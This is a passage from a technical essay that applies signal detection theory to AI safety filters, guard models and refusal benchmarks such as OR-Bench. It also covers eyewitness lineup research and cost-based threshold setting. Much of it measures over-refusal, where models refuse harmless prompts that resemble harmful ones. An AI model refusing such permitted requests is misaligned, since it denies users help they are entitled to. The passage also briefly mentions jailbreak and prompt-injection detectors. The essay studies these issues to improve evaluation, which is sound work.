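| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.15 | 0.67 | 0.40 | −0.09 |

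Both GPT models separate the two classes better than OLMo and Llama at every slope shown, even if the slope differs between models. The other comparisons depend on the assumed slope. If all slopes were 0.66, the two GPT models would have equal sensitivity. OLMo's estimated sensitivity is three times Llama's at a slope of 1 but lower than Llama's at 0.5. These two are hard to compare because their thresholds are far apart, and the tester has to guess the shape of the curve between them.

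A report could give GPT-5.4-mini's result as "2.16 assuming equal spreads, and 1.9 to 2.2 for slopes from 0.5 to 1.5", and state the sampling error separately. A larger test would reduce the sampling error, but only a second operating point or graded scores can narrow the 1.9 to 2.2 range.

Sometimes no assumption is needed. If one system has both a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate on the same items, it does better at those false-alarm rates, whatever the spreads. A tester who has another classifier's full curve can also read off its hit rate at the model's false-alarm rate. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues did this with their classifier for toxic protein sequences. Under the narrower of two ways of reading its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 28.1% of the toxin stand-ins with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. At the same false-alarm rate, the classifier caught 92.1%.

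This kind of comparison is limited at both low and high false-alarm rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no false alarms, so there was no point on the classifier's curve to compare it with. Under the broader reading, Claude Sonnet 5 had a false-alarm rate of 37.6%, and at that rate almost any decent classifier would catch nearly everything. The comparison is more informative at low rates, but there it depends on only a handful of benign sequences.

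### Ranking guards by recall

Harsh and colleagues rank their 14 guards by recall, or hit rate, because they consider missing harmful content worse than flagging safe content. That may be a good reason to choose a low threshold, but recall alone doesn't show which guard best separates harmful from safe content, since a guard that flagged every text would rank first.

| Guard | Rank by recall | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
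|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 1 | 84.0% | 46.1% | 1.09 | −0.45 |
| Nemotron Safety | 2 | 77.3% | 31.2% | 1.24 | −0.13 |
| Granite Guardian | 5 | 68.8% | 25.1% | 1.16 | 0.09 |
| ShieldGemma | 11 | 45.5% | 11.9% | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 13 | 24.9% | 7.2% | 0.78 | 1.07 |

Qwen3Guard ranks first only because Harsh and colleagues count "controversial" as unsafe. They note that it would have ranked tenth if they had counted "controversial" as safe.

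Qwen3Guard separates harmful from harmless texts better than ShieldGemma does. At its stricter setting, it catches 46.8% of harmful texts with a 6.9% false-alarm rate, so it has both a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate than ShieldGemma. The recall ranking is not good evidence of this difference, and neither is a single d′, which is about equal for the two models.

In the same setting, Qwen3Guard catches almost twice as many harmful texts as GPT-OSS Safeguard, the largest model tested, at nearly the same false-alarm rate. Harsh and colleagues suggest that larger guards may have more conservative thresholds, but a high threshold can't fully explain this gap.

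All the safe texts in this benchmark come from one source, while some of the harmful ones come from three others. A guard's d′ may therefore partly reflect how well it handles differences between the sources. The paper's tables of correct and incorrect decisions also imply higher false-alarm rates for several guards than its precision figures do, including about 26% for ShieldGemma. If the tables are right, ShieldGemma's d′ is lower still.

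### What a correlation across models shows

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on OR-Bench and found that models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard benign ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They concluded that most models "simply trade over-refusal for safety".

The correlation is good evidence that the models' thresholds differ a lot. It doesn't show that they separate harmful from benign prompts equally well. If d′ and c vary independently from model to model, with standard deviations σ_d and σ_c, the correlation between z(H) and z(F) is:

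r = (σ_c² − σ_d²/4) / (σ_c² + σ_d²/4)

A rank correlation of 0.89 then implies that σ_d is a little under half of σ_c. Benign refusal rates in OR-Bench range from 3.0% to 99.8%, so σ_c would be about 1.2 and σ_d about 0.5. A model one standard deviation above the average d′ and a model one standard deviation below it would differ by about 1, which is a large difference.

The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 62% of toxic prompts and 12.7% of the hard benign ones, which gives a d′ of 1.45. Llama 3 70B refused more of the toxic prompts but had a d′ of 1.11 on the same prompts. Llama 3 70B would rank higher if both models had a slope below about 0.6.

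The choice of prompts also affects the measured rates. OR-Bench's hard prompts are ones that leading models had refused, so those models' false-alarm rates on them are especially high. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that two models' internal representations of the hard prompts are closer to those of harmful prompts than to those of benign ones. The closer the hard prompts are to harmful ones, the more similar a model's refusal rates for the two will be.

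A correlation across models also can't show what would happen if a developer made one model safer. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt that told models to be both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and 55 on benign ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points.

Estimates of the correlation vary across newer benchmarks. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports 0.836 and cites as typical the Qwen 3.5 models, which score 98% to 99% on safety but answer only 78% to 84% of benign prompts. If the safety score is read as a hit rate, though, these models have a d′ of about 3, so they separate harmful from benign prompts well even though they refuse too readily.

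*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found almost no correlation among 72 models between carrying out harmful instructions and refusing benign ones. It concludes that the safer models aren't simply refusing everything, which is reasonable, since the average false-alarm rate was only 11.9%. But the models could have quite different thresholds, because the formula gives a correlation of zero whenever σ_d is twice σ_c. The trade-off was strong within the Claude family and within the Gemini family, though each had only seven models.

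### The eyewitness lineup dispute

Psychologists long argued over the same problem in police lineups. In a simultaneous lineup, the witness sees all the faces at once, typically the suspect and five fillers who are known to be innocent. In a sequential lineup, the witness sees them one at a time. The choice matters because mistaken identification contributed to about 70% of the more than 350 wrongful convictions in the United States that DNA evidence later overturned, as *A perceptual scaling approach to eyewitness identification* reports.

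For decades, researchers compared simultaneous and sequential lineups using the diagnosticity ratio, the rate at which witnesses identify guilty suspects divided by the rate at which they identify innocent ones. Sequential lineups often had the higher ratio, so they seemed better. But as *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* points out, the ratio also rises when witnesses become more cautious. With a d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold, witnesses identify 84.1% of guilty suspects and 15.9% of innocent ones, a ratio of about 5. If the threshold goes up by one standard deviation, the rates fall to 50% and 2.3%, and the ratio rises to about 22 with no improvement in memory.

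Wixted and Mickes argued in 2012 that researchers should compare whole ROC curves instead. According to *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, the first study to do so unexpectedly favored simultaneous lineups, as has every significant difference found in laboratory studies since. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* describes Wixted and Mickes's proposed explanation, which is that a witness who sees all the faces together can notice which features they share, such as hair color, and ignore those features.

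Critics replied that an ROC curve from a lineup doesn't measure memory alone. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* simulated witnesses with equally strong memories in both procedures, and the curves still differed. The simulated sequential lineup ended as soon as the witness picked a face. A witness with a very low threshold would often pick a filler before reaching the guilty suspect, so beyond a certain point, lowering the threshold reduced the hit rate. In the extreme case, the witness always picked the first face, which was the guilty suspect's one time in six.

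*Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* adds that the usual ROC analysis doesn't separately use how often witnesses pick fillers or reject the whole lineup. It also cites several studies that found no difference between the procedures. The critics therefore dispute what the curves mean, but their arguments don't justify using the diagnosticity ratio.

Rotello, Heit and Dubé (2015) argued more broadly that repeating a study with an unsuitable measure can make a wrong conclusion look well established. This could happen with d′ for Filter X. Suppose two teams test the filter separately, one at its strictest threshold and one at its most lenient, and both assume equal spreads. With 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts each, the difference of 0.41 between their results has a standard error of 0.28, and they would probably attribute it to chance. With 1,000 of each, the standard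 error falls to 0.13, and they would report a significant difference even though both tested the same filter.

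## Testing whether an intervention improved separation or moved the threshold

A developer who compares a filter before and after an intervention, such as a new system prompt or another round of training, can mistake a threshold shift for a change in separation. When the score distributions for the two classes have unequal spreads, d′ varies along a single ROC curve, so moving the threshold alone can change it. A sound comparison therefore needs more than one operating point both before and after the intervention.

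### Designing the comparison

The tester gives both versions the same harmful and benign items, leaving out any that the developer used in the intervention, and keeps the policy line, the grader and the rule for counting refusals the same. Using the same items removes differences in difficulty and, as with DeLong's test, makes the comparison more precise. The tester can get a confidence interval for the change by bootstrapping the items, keeping each item's "before" and "after" results together.

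Each version needs several operating points. A classifier's graded scores provide them. For a model that only answers or refuses, the tester has to vary its readiness to refuse, perhaps with system prompts that range from permissive to strict or with different training checkpoints. The tester can then fit a z-ROC line to each version's points and compare d_a, or compare hit rates at the same false-alarm rate.

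To claim that separation stayed the same, the tester needs an equivalence test. A test for a difference isn't enough, because a small one will usually find no significant change in d′ even when there is one. For an equivalence test, the tester first sets a margin, the largest change in d′ that would be too small to matter. If the 90% confidence interval for the change lies inside the margin, the tester can call the two versions equivalent.

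Suppose d′ rises by 0.05, and a change of up to 0.25 in either direction counts as negligible. With a standard error of 0.05, the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.13. All of it is within the negligible range, so separation stayed about the same. With a standard error of 0.20, the interval runs from −0.28 to 0.38, and the tester can't say whether separation changed. The rise is not statistically significant in either case.

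The equivalence margin should reflect what a change in d′ would mean in use. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a filter with a d′ of 2.5 catches 80% of harmful items, and one with a d′ of 2.25 catches 73%. A developer who couldn't accept that loss would need a margin smaller than 0.25. Even with a margin of 0.25, a tester would need about 1,800 harmful and 1,800 benign items per version to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when nothing has changed, if the two versions received different items. If they received the same items and the sampling errors in their d′ estimates had a correlation of 0.6, about 700 of each would be enough.

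### Along the curve, to another curve, or both

An intervention can move a filter along its ROC curve, move it to another curve, or do both. In the table, a filter starts with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and each intervention raises the hit rate to 85%.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Along the same curve | 85% | 12.9% | 2.17 | 0.05 |
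| To a better curve, same c | 85% | 1.6% | 3.19 | 0.56 |
| Both | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |

In the last row, c falls from 0.56 to 0.30 although the threshold is still 1.64 standard deviations above the benign mean. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the benign and harmful means, and the midpoint rose when the harmful scores did. A change in c therefore doesn't prove that the threshold moved, and the tester should also check the false-alarm rate.

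The table assumes equal spreads. If the z-ROC slope is s, moving the threshold along one curve changes d′ by:

Δd′ = [2(1 − s) / (1 + s)] × Δc

With a slope of 0.8, d′ rises by 0.22 for every 1 that c rises. The tester can multiply the measured change in c by 0.22 to see how much of the measured change in d′ it could explain.

### System prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth used the same-items design to study system prompts. They wrote eight families of prompts, each with a different priority: answer directly, refuse unsafe requests, clarify unclear ones, rely on sufficient evidence, follow higher-ranking instructions, treat quoted text as data, offer safe help, or analyze supplied text without obeying it. Each family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit prompts said when to apply it, and "explicit with fallback" prompts also said what to do in other or uncertain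 cases. They wrote three wordings for each combination of family and clarity level, for a total of 72 prompts.

Ten of the 13 models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth pooled the three wordings and calculated d′ and c for each of the 312 combinations of model, family and clarity. They measured each factor's effect using partial η², the share of the variation that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain.

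The choice of model had the largest effect on both sensitivity (d′, partial η² = 0.914) and threshold (c, partial η² = 0.942). The family of system prompt affected c (partial η² = 0.286) more than d′ (partial η² = 0.080). Average c ranged from 0.302 with Refuse prompts to 0.553 with Answer prompts, and all 13 models refused more readily with Refuse prompts. The same change in prompts raised d′ in some models and lowered it in others.

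Clearer prompts lowered c from 0.506 to 0.435 and then 0.363, while d′ stayed near 2.4 (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). With vague prompts, a model with these average values would refuse 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones. With the clearest prompts, it would refuse 80% and 5.8%, respectively.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested whether clarity changed d′ and found no significant difference. They didn't test for equivalence, but their published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.03 for the change in d′ from the vaguest to the clearest prompts. The 90% interval for that change runs from about 0 to 0.10, so it would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.15. This is good evidence that clarity had little average effect on separation across these models.

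It is less certain that clarity itself lowered c. The vague Answer prompts only tell the model to be helpful, but some of the fallback versions also tell it to refuse clearly harmful requests. The Clarify and Evidence families gain similar instructions. Models may have refused more because more prompts mentioned refusing.

The gap between 0.286 and 0.080 also overstates how differently prompt families affected the two measures, because the standard error of c is half that of d′, which raises c's partial η². In raw units, the families' averages differed by up to 0.25 in c and by at least 0.21 in d′. The shift in c still had over twice the effect on refusal rates, because a change of 0.25 in c moves both z(H) and z(F) by 0.25, while a change of 0.21 in d′ moves each by only about 0.1.

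### Did Answer prompts improve separation?

Answer prompts had the highest c and a higher d′ (2.46) than Evidence prompts (2.25) or Clarify prompts (2.28). Both differences in d′ were statistically significant. Models may separate unsafe requests from safe ones better when told to answer directly, but unequal spreads could produce the same pattern. With a slope below 1, the prompts with the highest threshold would have a higher d′ even if every prompt left the model on the same curve.

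Unequal spreads could explain part of the 0.21 difference in d′, but probably not all of it. No family had an average c below 0.302, so Answer and Evidence prompts differed by at most 0.25 in c. By the formula above, a slope of 0.8 would then account for at most 0.06 of the difference in d′. The slope would have to be about 0.4 or lower to account for all of it.

The way the study counted responses may also explain the result. Clarify prompts raised the share of replies that asked a clarifying question from 32% to 47%, and Evidence prompts also encourage questions. The signal detection analysis counts a question as a non-refusal. If a model responds with a question to a harmful request that it would otherwise have refused, its hit rate falls, even if it detected the harm just as well.

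Gupta and Tanwisuth drew each ROC curve from an average d′ and assumed equal spreads, so the curves can't show whether a prompt changed a model's separation or only moved its threshold. But they have at least eight operating points for every model, all on the same items. Fitting a z-ROC line to each model's points would estimate its slope, and points far from the line would suggest that a prompt had changed the model's separation.

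### Small samples and an automated judge

Because the three frontier models received only 28 to 30 requests each, Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis with the ten fully tested models, then with all 13 models on the same 28 requests. The table shows partial η² for each analysis.

| | Prompt family, d′ | Prompt family, c | Clarity, d′ | Clarity, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, all available requests | 0.080 | 0.286 | 0.014 | 0.188 |
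| Ten models, 850 requests | 0.063 | 0.360 | 0.002 | 0.260 |
| All 13 models, same 28 requests | 0.060 | 0.215 | 0.013 | 0.098 |

The pattern holds in all three, and the ten-model analysis is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on small samples. The set of 28 contains only eight unsafe requests, far too few to estimate a frontier model's hit rate well, so the study is much better evidence about open-weight models than about frontier ones.

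The automated judge is another source of error. A human rater labeled 105 of the frontier models' responses and agreed with the judge on 68.6% of them. Most disagreements were about "safe help", where a model declines the dangerous part of a request but offers something useful. A disagreement affects d′ and c only if it changes whether a response counts as a refusal. The judge labeled 18 of the 21 responses that the rater called refusals as refusals, but it did the same for 6 of the 27 that the rater called safe help.

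If the judge makes the same errors under every system prompt, comparisons between prompts should still be roughly right. But Safe Help prompts produce more of the responses it tends to misjudge, so some of their apparent effect on refusals could come from the judge's errors.

### Steering and training

Dong and colleagues tried to move the criterion without changing sensitivity. Their FLIPACT test, described earlier, measures decisions to act, not refusals of harmful requests. Sensitivity is the slope of the curve fitted to a model's "yes" answers, and the criterion is the point where that curve crosses 50%. A rule fixes the zero point, so the midpoint problem in the table of outcomes doesn't arise.

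Their first method, steering, changes a model's hidden states while it generates an answer. They found the direction that best predicted the model's own "yes" and "no" answers, then added a multiple of it to the hidden states. They tested this on When2Call, a benchmark of decisions about whether to call a tool. Steering lowered a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's c from 0.39 to −0.13 and raised the share of cases in which it called the tool from 37% to 55%.

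Dong and colleagues considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, so their result doesn't show that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged. For the Mistral model, they found no strength that met this condition on two of four other benchmarks. Of the 16 models they steered, 11 became significantly readier to act. Only four of those 11 showed an effect that was also much larger than the effect of steering in other directions at the same strength and largely independent of known directions for things like refusal.

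Dong and colleagues' second method built the shift into the model itself through distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's answer probabilities. They trained each of four models to match a steered copy of itself, using half of the FLIPACT questions for training and the other half for testing. For comparison, they trained the same models on the correct answers.

| Model | Sensitivity before | After distillation | After training on answers | Criterion before | After distillation | After training on answers |
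|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | 2.17 | 0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | 3.47 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Distillation lowered the criterion for acting in all four models, and the change was statistically significant in all but Gemma, where it narrowly missed significance. A random direction of the same strength moved the criterion at most a fifth as far. Sensitivity didn't change significantly in any model, but that alone is weak evidence that it stayed the same. Mistral's, for example, fell by 0.17, more than a quarter of its original value, with an error of 0.10.

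Dong and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which ruled out changes in sensitivity larger than 0.12 in either direction for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma. That limit is fairly tight for Qwen3.5-9B, but it is a third of Gemma's original sensitivity. The tests were inconclusive for Qwen3-8B and Mistral.

The evidence from other benchmarks is stronger. On five tests unrelated to FLIPACT, Dong and colleagues calculated AUC from the probabilities of the models' answers. Every change in AUC was equivalent to zero within a margin of 0.02, while c moved toward acting, as expected if the models moved along the same curve. Accuracy also changed as expected. It rose by up to six percentage points where a model was initially too reluctant to act, and usually fell slightly where it was already too ready to act.

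Training on the correct answers more than doubled sensitivity in two of the models and raised it by at least 60% in all four. It also brought the criterion close to zero. Part of the shift in criterion comes from the rise in sensitivity, because the FLIPACT criterion is roughly proportional to c/d′, so it shrinks as sensitivity rises. For Qwen3-8B, the rise in sensitivity alone would have lowered the criterion from 2.33 to about 1.0. It ended at −0.02, so training moved the threshold too.

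The gain in sensitivity didn't carry over to the other benchmarks, where training on shuffled answers changed results about as much as training on correct ones. A developer who tested the model only on questions like those used in training would have overestimated how widely it had improved.

### Sampling temperature

Raising the sampling temperature makes a model's choice of words more random. Cacioli predicted that this would work like moving a threshold, changing c but not AUC. Three small language models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for 168,000 trials in total. The evidence score was the average log-probability of the words in the model's answer, and AUC measured how well this score separated correct answers from wrong ones.

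Cacioli set an equivalence margin of 0.016 for AUC before collecting the data. Changing the temperature raised AUC by 0.071 to 0.146, far outside the margin, and also raised the decision criterion, c. For the base version of Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, AUC rose from 0.751 to 0.857 and c from −2.51 to −1.43.

AUC rose even though Llama's share of correct answers on the same trivia questions fell from 59.2% to 33.6%, so the rise doesn't mean that the models had more knowledge. A higher temperature changes which answer the model gives, so a question in the "correct" group at one temperature could be in the "wrong" group at another. AUC therefore compared different groups of questions at different temperatures.

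Refusal tests avoid this problem because the harmful or benign label belongs to the prompt and doesn't change with the model's reply. Cacioli's result shows why a before-and-after test has to keep the labels fixed as well as the items. But it concerns factual answers, and doesn't show that a higher temperature would help a model tell harmful requests from benign ones.

The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature, and as low as 0.52 for trivia questions. No one has shown that refusals have a slope that low, but if they did, the difference in c between Answer and Evidence prompts could explain up to 0.16 of the 0.21 difference in d′.

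Cacioli also tested a system prompt that asked for caution, and the result was quite different from Gupta and Tanwisuth's. The prompt shifted c by at most 0.11 but lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25. Cacioli interprets this as the prompt disrupting the models instead of simply making them more cautious. This small exploratory test on factual questions is a reason to measure each prompt's effect on separation.

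The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. Cacioli compared Llama 3's base version with its instruction-tuned version, which has extra training to follow requests. Their d_a values were similar (1.45 and 1.39), but their c values differed by 0.48, so Cacioli concluded that instruction tuning mainly moves the threshold. Yet their AUCs were 0.836 and 0.773, a difference almost four times the margin Cacioli had set for temperature. By that standard, the two versions don't separate correct answers from wrong ones equally well.

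### Training designed to improve separation

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a training method called Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR). It builds on the observation that teaching a model to refuse one prompt makes it more likely to refuse similar ones. They found that models treat toxic prompts and harmless lookalikes as very similar, so learning to refuse the toxic prompts makes models more likely to refuse the harmless ones too.

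Lu and colleagues claim in an ICLR paper that DCR improves a model's ability to tell toxic prompts from harmless lookalikes. DCR adds a short stage before the usual safety training. This stage uses 500 toxic prompts and 250 harmless lookalikes, and adjusts the model's hidden states at a middle layer so that those for prompts in the same group move closer together and those for prompts in different groups move apart. The model then learns to refuse from 1,000 other toxic prompts, mixed with 20,000 ordinary instructions.

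The table compares DCR with the usual safety training and with a version that adds the harmless lookalikes directly to the training data. The first column of results gives the share of responses to 938 toxic prompts that Llama Guard judged safe. The other columns give the share of harmless prompts the model answered on four benchmarks.

| Model | Training | Safe responses | OR-Bench | CoCoNot | OKTest | PHTest |
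|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Usual | 72% | 72% | 88% | 75% | 75% |
| | Usual plus lookalikes | 77% | 69% | 90% | 76% | 75% |
| | DCR | 81% | 83% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual | 95% | 34% | 87% | 87% | 80% |
| | Usual plus lookalikes | 95% | 53% | 89% | 85% | 83% |
| | DCR | 94% | 71% | 96% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B | Usual | 93% | 59% | 94% | 89% | 85% |
| | Usual plus lookalikes | 91% | 59% | 96% | 87% | 85% |
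| | DCR | 91% | 85% | 99% | 92% | 90% |

These results mostly support the claim. With DCR, the smallest model gave more safe responses to toxic prompts and answered more harmless prompts on every benchmark. If safe responses are a fair stand-in for refusals, a threshold change alone can't explain both improvements.

For Llama 3, DCR lowered the safe-response rate by two points compared with the usual training. Its gains on OKTest and PHTest are small enough that a higher threshold on the same curve could explain them, with slopes of about 0.8 on OKTest and 0.6 on PHTest. The version trained with lookalikes is a better comparison because it has the same safe-response rate as DCR, 91%. DCR answered a larger share of harmless prompts than that version on all four benchmarks, including 26 points more on OR-Bench.

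The safety score is an imperfect measure of the hit rate because Llama Guard counts any harmless reply to a toxic prompt as safe, even if the model didn't refuse. If the usual training made a model refuse 90% of toxic prompts, and half of its other replies were harmless, it would score 95%. A model that refused 80% and gave harmless replies to 70% of the rest would score 94%. Qwen2.5-7B's two scores were 95% and 94%, so its hit rate could have fallen by ten points while its safety score fell by one.

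In that case, a higher threshold could explain the gain on OR-Bench if the slope were about 0.46. If the hit rate had fallen by only one point, the slope would have to be about 0.1, which is much less plausible. The published rates for this model therefore aren't enough to determine how much of the change came from better separation, and a d′ calculated from them would look more precise than it is. A harmless answer may be just as good as a refusal to a user, but a hit rate measures only refusals.

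Lu and colleagues report refusal rates for the smallest model at successive stages of safety training, which gives several operating points for each method. As the usual training made the model refuse more toxic prompts, it also made the model answer far fewer harmless ones, whereas the DCR model continued to answer most of them. The two methods' operating points therefore appear to lie on different curves. But the harmless prompts came from XSTest, and DCR had used the same 250 prompts in training, so the gap could be smaller on new ones.

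The results were similar with a graded score. Lu and colleagues added up the probabilities that the model gave to a list of common refusal phrases. During the usual training, this total rose for toxic prompts, lookalike prompts (again from XSTest) and ordinary prompts. With DCR, it rose only for the toxic ones.

DCR isn't clearly better than every alternative. On Qwen2.5-7B, an existing method called Surgical, which edits the model's hidden states as it answers, gave 93% safe responses and answered 71% of the OR-Bench prompts, almost the same as DCR. DCR's advantage there was in answer quality. An automated judge preferred its answers to those of the model trained the usual way 45.8% of the time, compared with 35.7% for Surgical's.

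Results from other judges supported the main comparison for the smallest model. OpenAI's moderation service rated 92% of the DCR model's responses to toxic prompts safe, compared with 86% after the usual training, and DCR also answered more harmless prompts when judged by two GPT models. DCR's OR-Bench result is 83% in the paper's main table but 93% in two later tables for the same settings. Both figures are well above the 72% for the usual training, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion. A much stronger test of the claim would measure refusal rates for both toxic and harmless prompts at each training stage, on a benchmark that DCR had not trained on.

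## Setting a threshold and checking that it holds on new traffic

Two platforms can need different thresholds for the same filter, because the best threshold depends on how common harmful requests are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A developer who can estimate both can use signal detection theory to calculate the threshold with the least expected harm from misses and false alarms.

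### The cost-minimizing rule

Suppose a request with a given score is harmful with probability q. Let C_miss be the loss from a miss and C_FA the loss from a false alarm. The expected loss is q × C_miss if the filter lets the request through and (1 − q) × C_FA if it flags the request. The developer should flag the request whenever letting it through has the higher expected loss.

The probability q depends on the prevalence p and on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often harmful requests get that score than benign ones do. Bayes' rule combines the two, and the condition for flagging becomes:

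likelihood ratio > β, where β = [(1 − p) / p] × [C_FA / C_miss]

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the same formula for a person classifying signals without help. They express how bad each type of error is as the difference in value between the right decision and the wrong one.

If the two score distributions are normal with equal spreads, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′ times the score's distance from the midpoint. The best criterion is therefore:

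c = ln β / d′

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and the filter has a d′ of 2. Then β is 99/1,000, or 0.099, and c is −2.31/2, or −1.16. At that threshold the filter catches 98% of harmful requests but also flags 56% of benign ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag about 9,840 of the 10,000 harmful ones and 556,000 of the 990,000 benign ones.

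No other threshold does better at those costs. If a developer raised it until the filter flagged only 5% of benign requests, the filter would catch 64% of harmful ones, and the total cost would be about five times as high. Reducing false alarms without adding many misses requires a filter that better separates harmful requests from benign ones. The table shows the best threshold for filters with different values of d′, with costs in units of one false alarm.

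| d′ | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.16 | 98.4% | 56.2% | 712,000 |
| 3 | −0.77 | 98.8% | 23.3% | 346,000 |
| 4 | −0.58 | 99.5% | 7.8% | 126,000 |
| 5 | −0.46 | 99.8% | 2.1% | 36,000 |

Better separation also makes the estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm matter less, which is useful because that estimate is usually a guess. If a miss could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best false-alarm rate ranges from 16% to 90% for a filter with a d′ of 2, but only from 0.6% to 6% for one with a d′ of 5.

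Prevalence affects the best threshold as much as cost does. If 0.1% of requests were harmful, β would be about 1, and the best threshold for the filter with a d′ of 2 would be at the midpoint, where it would flag 16% of benign requests. If half were harmful, as in many test sets, c would be −3.45 and the filter would flag 99% of benign requests. A developer who minimizes cost on a balanced test set will therefore choose a threshold that is much too low for ordinary traffic.

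When the spreads are unequal, the formula for c no longer applies, but the likelihood-ratio rule does, and a tester can estimate the ratio from the counts at each score. Of the 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts that Filter X graded earlier, 10 harmful and 100 benign ones got grade 1, a likelihood ratio of 0.1. This is just above 0.099, so with errors weighted this way, Filter X should flag everything. Filter Y's ratio at grade 1 is only 0.02, so it can let those prompts through and still catch 99% of harmful prompts while flagging half of the benign ones. X was better for a developer with a strict limit on false alarms, but Y is better when misses are weighted this heavily.

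### Simpler rules

Developers can rarely say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so they often decide what false-alarm rate they can tolerate, then choose the threshold that catches as many harmful items as possible within that limit. A limit is easy to explain and to check, but it still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is. For a filter with a d′ of 3, when 1% of items are harmful, a false-alarm limit of 1% is optimal only if a miss is about 8 times as bad as a false alarm. When 0.1% of items are harmful, a miss would have to be about 84 times as bad.

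Some developers choose the threshold with the highest F1 on a test set. F1 is twice the number of hits divided by the number of flagged items plus the number of harmful items. Flagging one more item that has probability q of being harmful adds 2q, on average, to the top of that fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1 only if q is more than half the current F1. Maximizing F1 therefore weights a miss (2 − F1)/F1 times as heavily as a false alarm. That ratio is 1.5 when F1 is 80% and 3 when it is 50%, which is very low for a filter meant to stop help with weapons.

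*GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) combines the two rules for a commercial detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that a model reads. Goehausen and Sousa choose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. They say users start to ignore or bypass a detector when its false-alarm rate exceeds about 1%.

Their results also show that F1 alone does not determine a threshold precisely. When they trained the detector five times on different parts of the data, the best threshold ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. Thresholds of 0.20 and 0.65 could give quite different false-alarm rates on other traffic, although Goehausen and Sousa describe the five thresholds as tightly clustered. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 84.4% on their data, which implies that about 73% of the items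 were attacks. With so few benign items, false alarms had little effect on F1.

Severity defaults, such as FlexGuard's 20, 40 and 60, base the threshold on how severe content must be to violate the policy. A new platform can use them before it has labeled any examples. But they don't account for prevalence or how serious each kind of error is, and they work only if a score of 40 indicates the same severity on the platform's content as on the developer's.

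### Two thresholds with human review between them

A developer can also set two thresholds and send items that score between them to a human reviewer. If each review costs C_R and the reviewer is always right, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to pass an item when q × C_miss is less than C_R, refuse it when (1 − q) × C_FA is less than C_R, and review everything else.

If a review is a fifth as bad as a false alarm, the filter with a d′ of 4 in the table would pass requests with less than a 0.02% chance of being harmful, refuse those with more than an 80% chance, and send the rest to human reviewers. It would refuse 0.02% of benign requests, compared with 7.8% for the best single threshold, and miss 0.14% of harmful ones instead of 0.5%. Errors and reviews together would fall from the equivalent of 126,000 false alarms per million requests to about 46,000, but people would have to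 review 155,000 of those requests.

Few services could review that much, so the thresholds also depend on how many reviewers are available. *QUEST* (2021) simulates review queues to find thresholds that make good use of reviewers' time. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes using one threshold to handle some posts automatically and leaving the others to moderators. The filter removes user-reported posts that have a high enough probability of harm. When it screens all new posts, which are too many for moderators to review, it instead skips those that are very likely harmless.

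A second threshold can also trigger a milder action. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) studies a Facebook classifier for violence and incitement that hides posts scoring above one threshold. Deletion is the stronger action.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. Douer and Meyer explain that a reviewer should need less evidence to call an item harmful if a reliable filter has flagged it, because harm is more common among flagged items. In their experiments, participants who were poor at the task relied too little on a system that was much better at it. They conclude that a person added to the process may not contribute anything meaningful.

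Sending items to review also makes a filter harder to score. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters that check an AI agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. One filter sent 47 of 560 dangerous actions to human review. Counting such cases as caught rather than missed reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favor of the filter that deferred more often.

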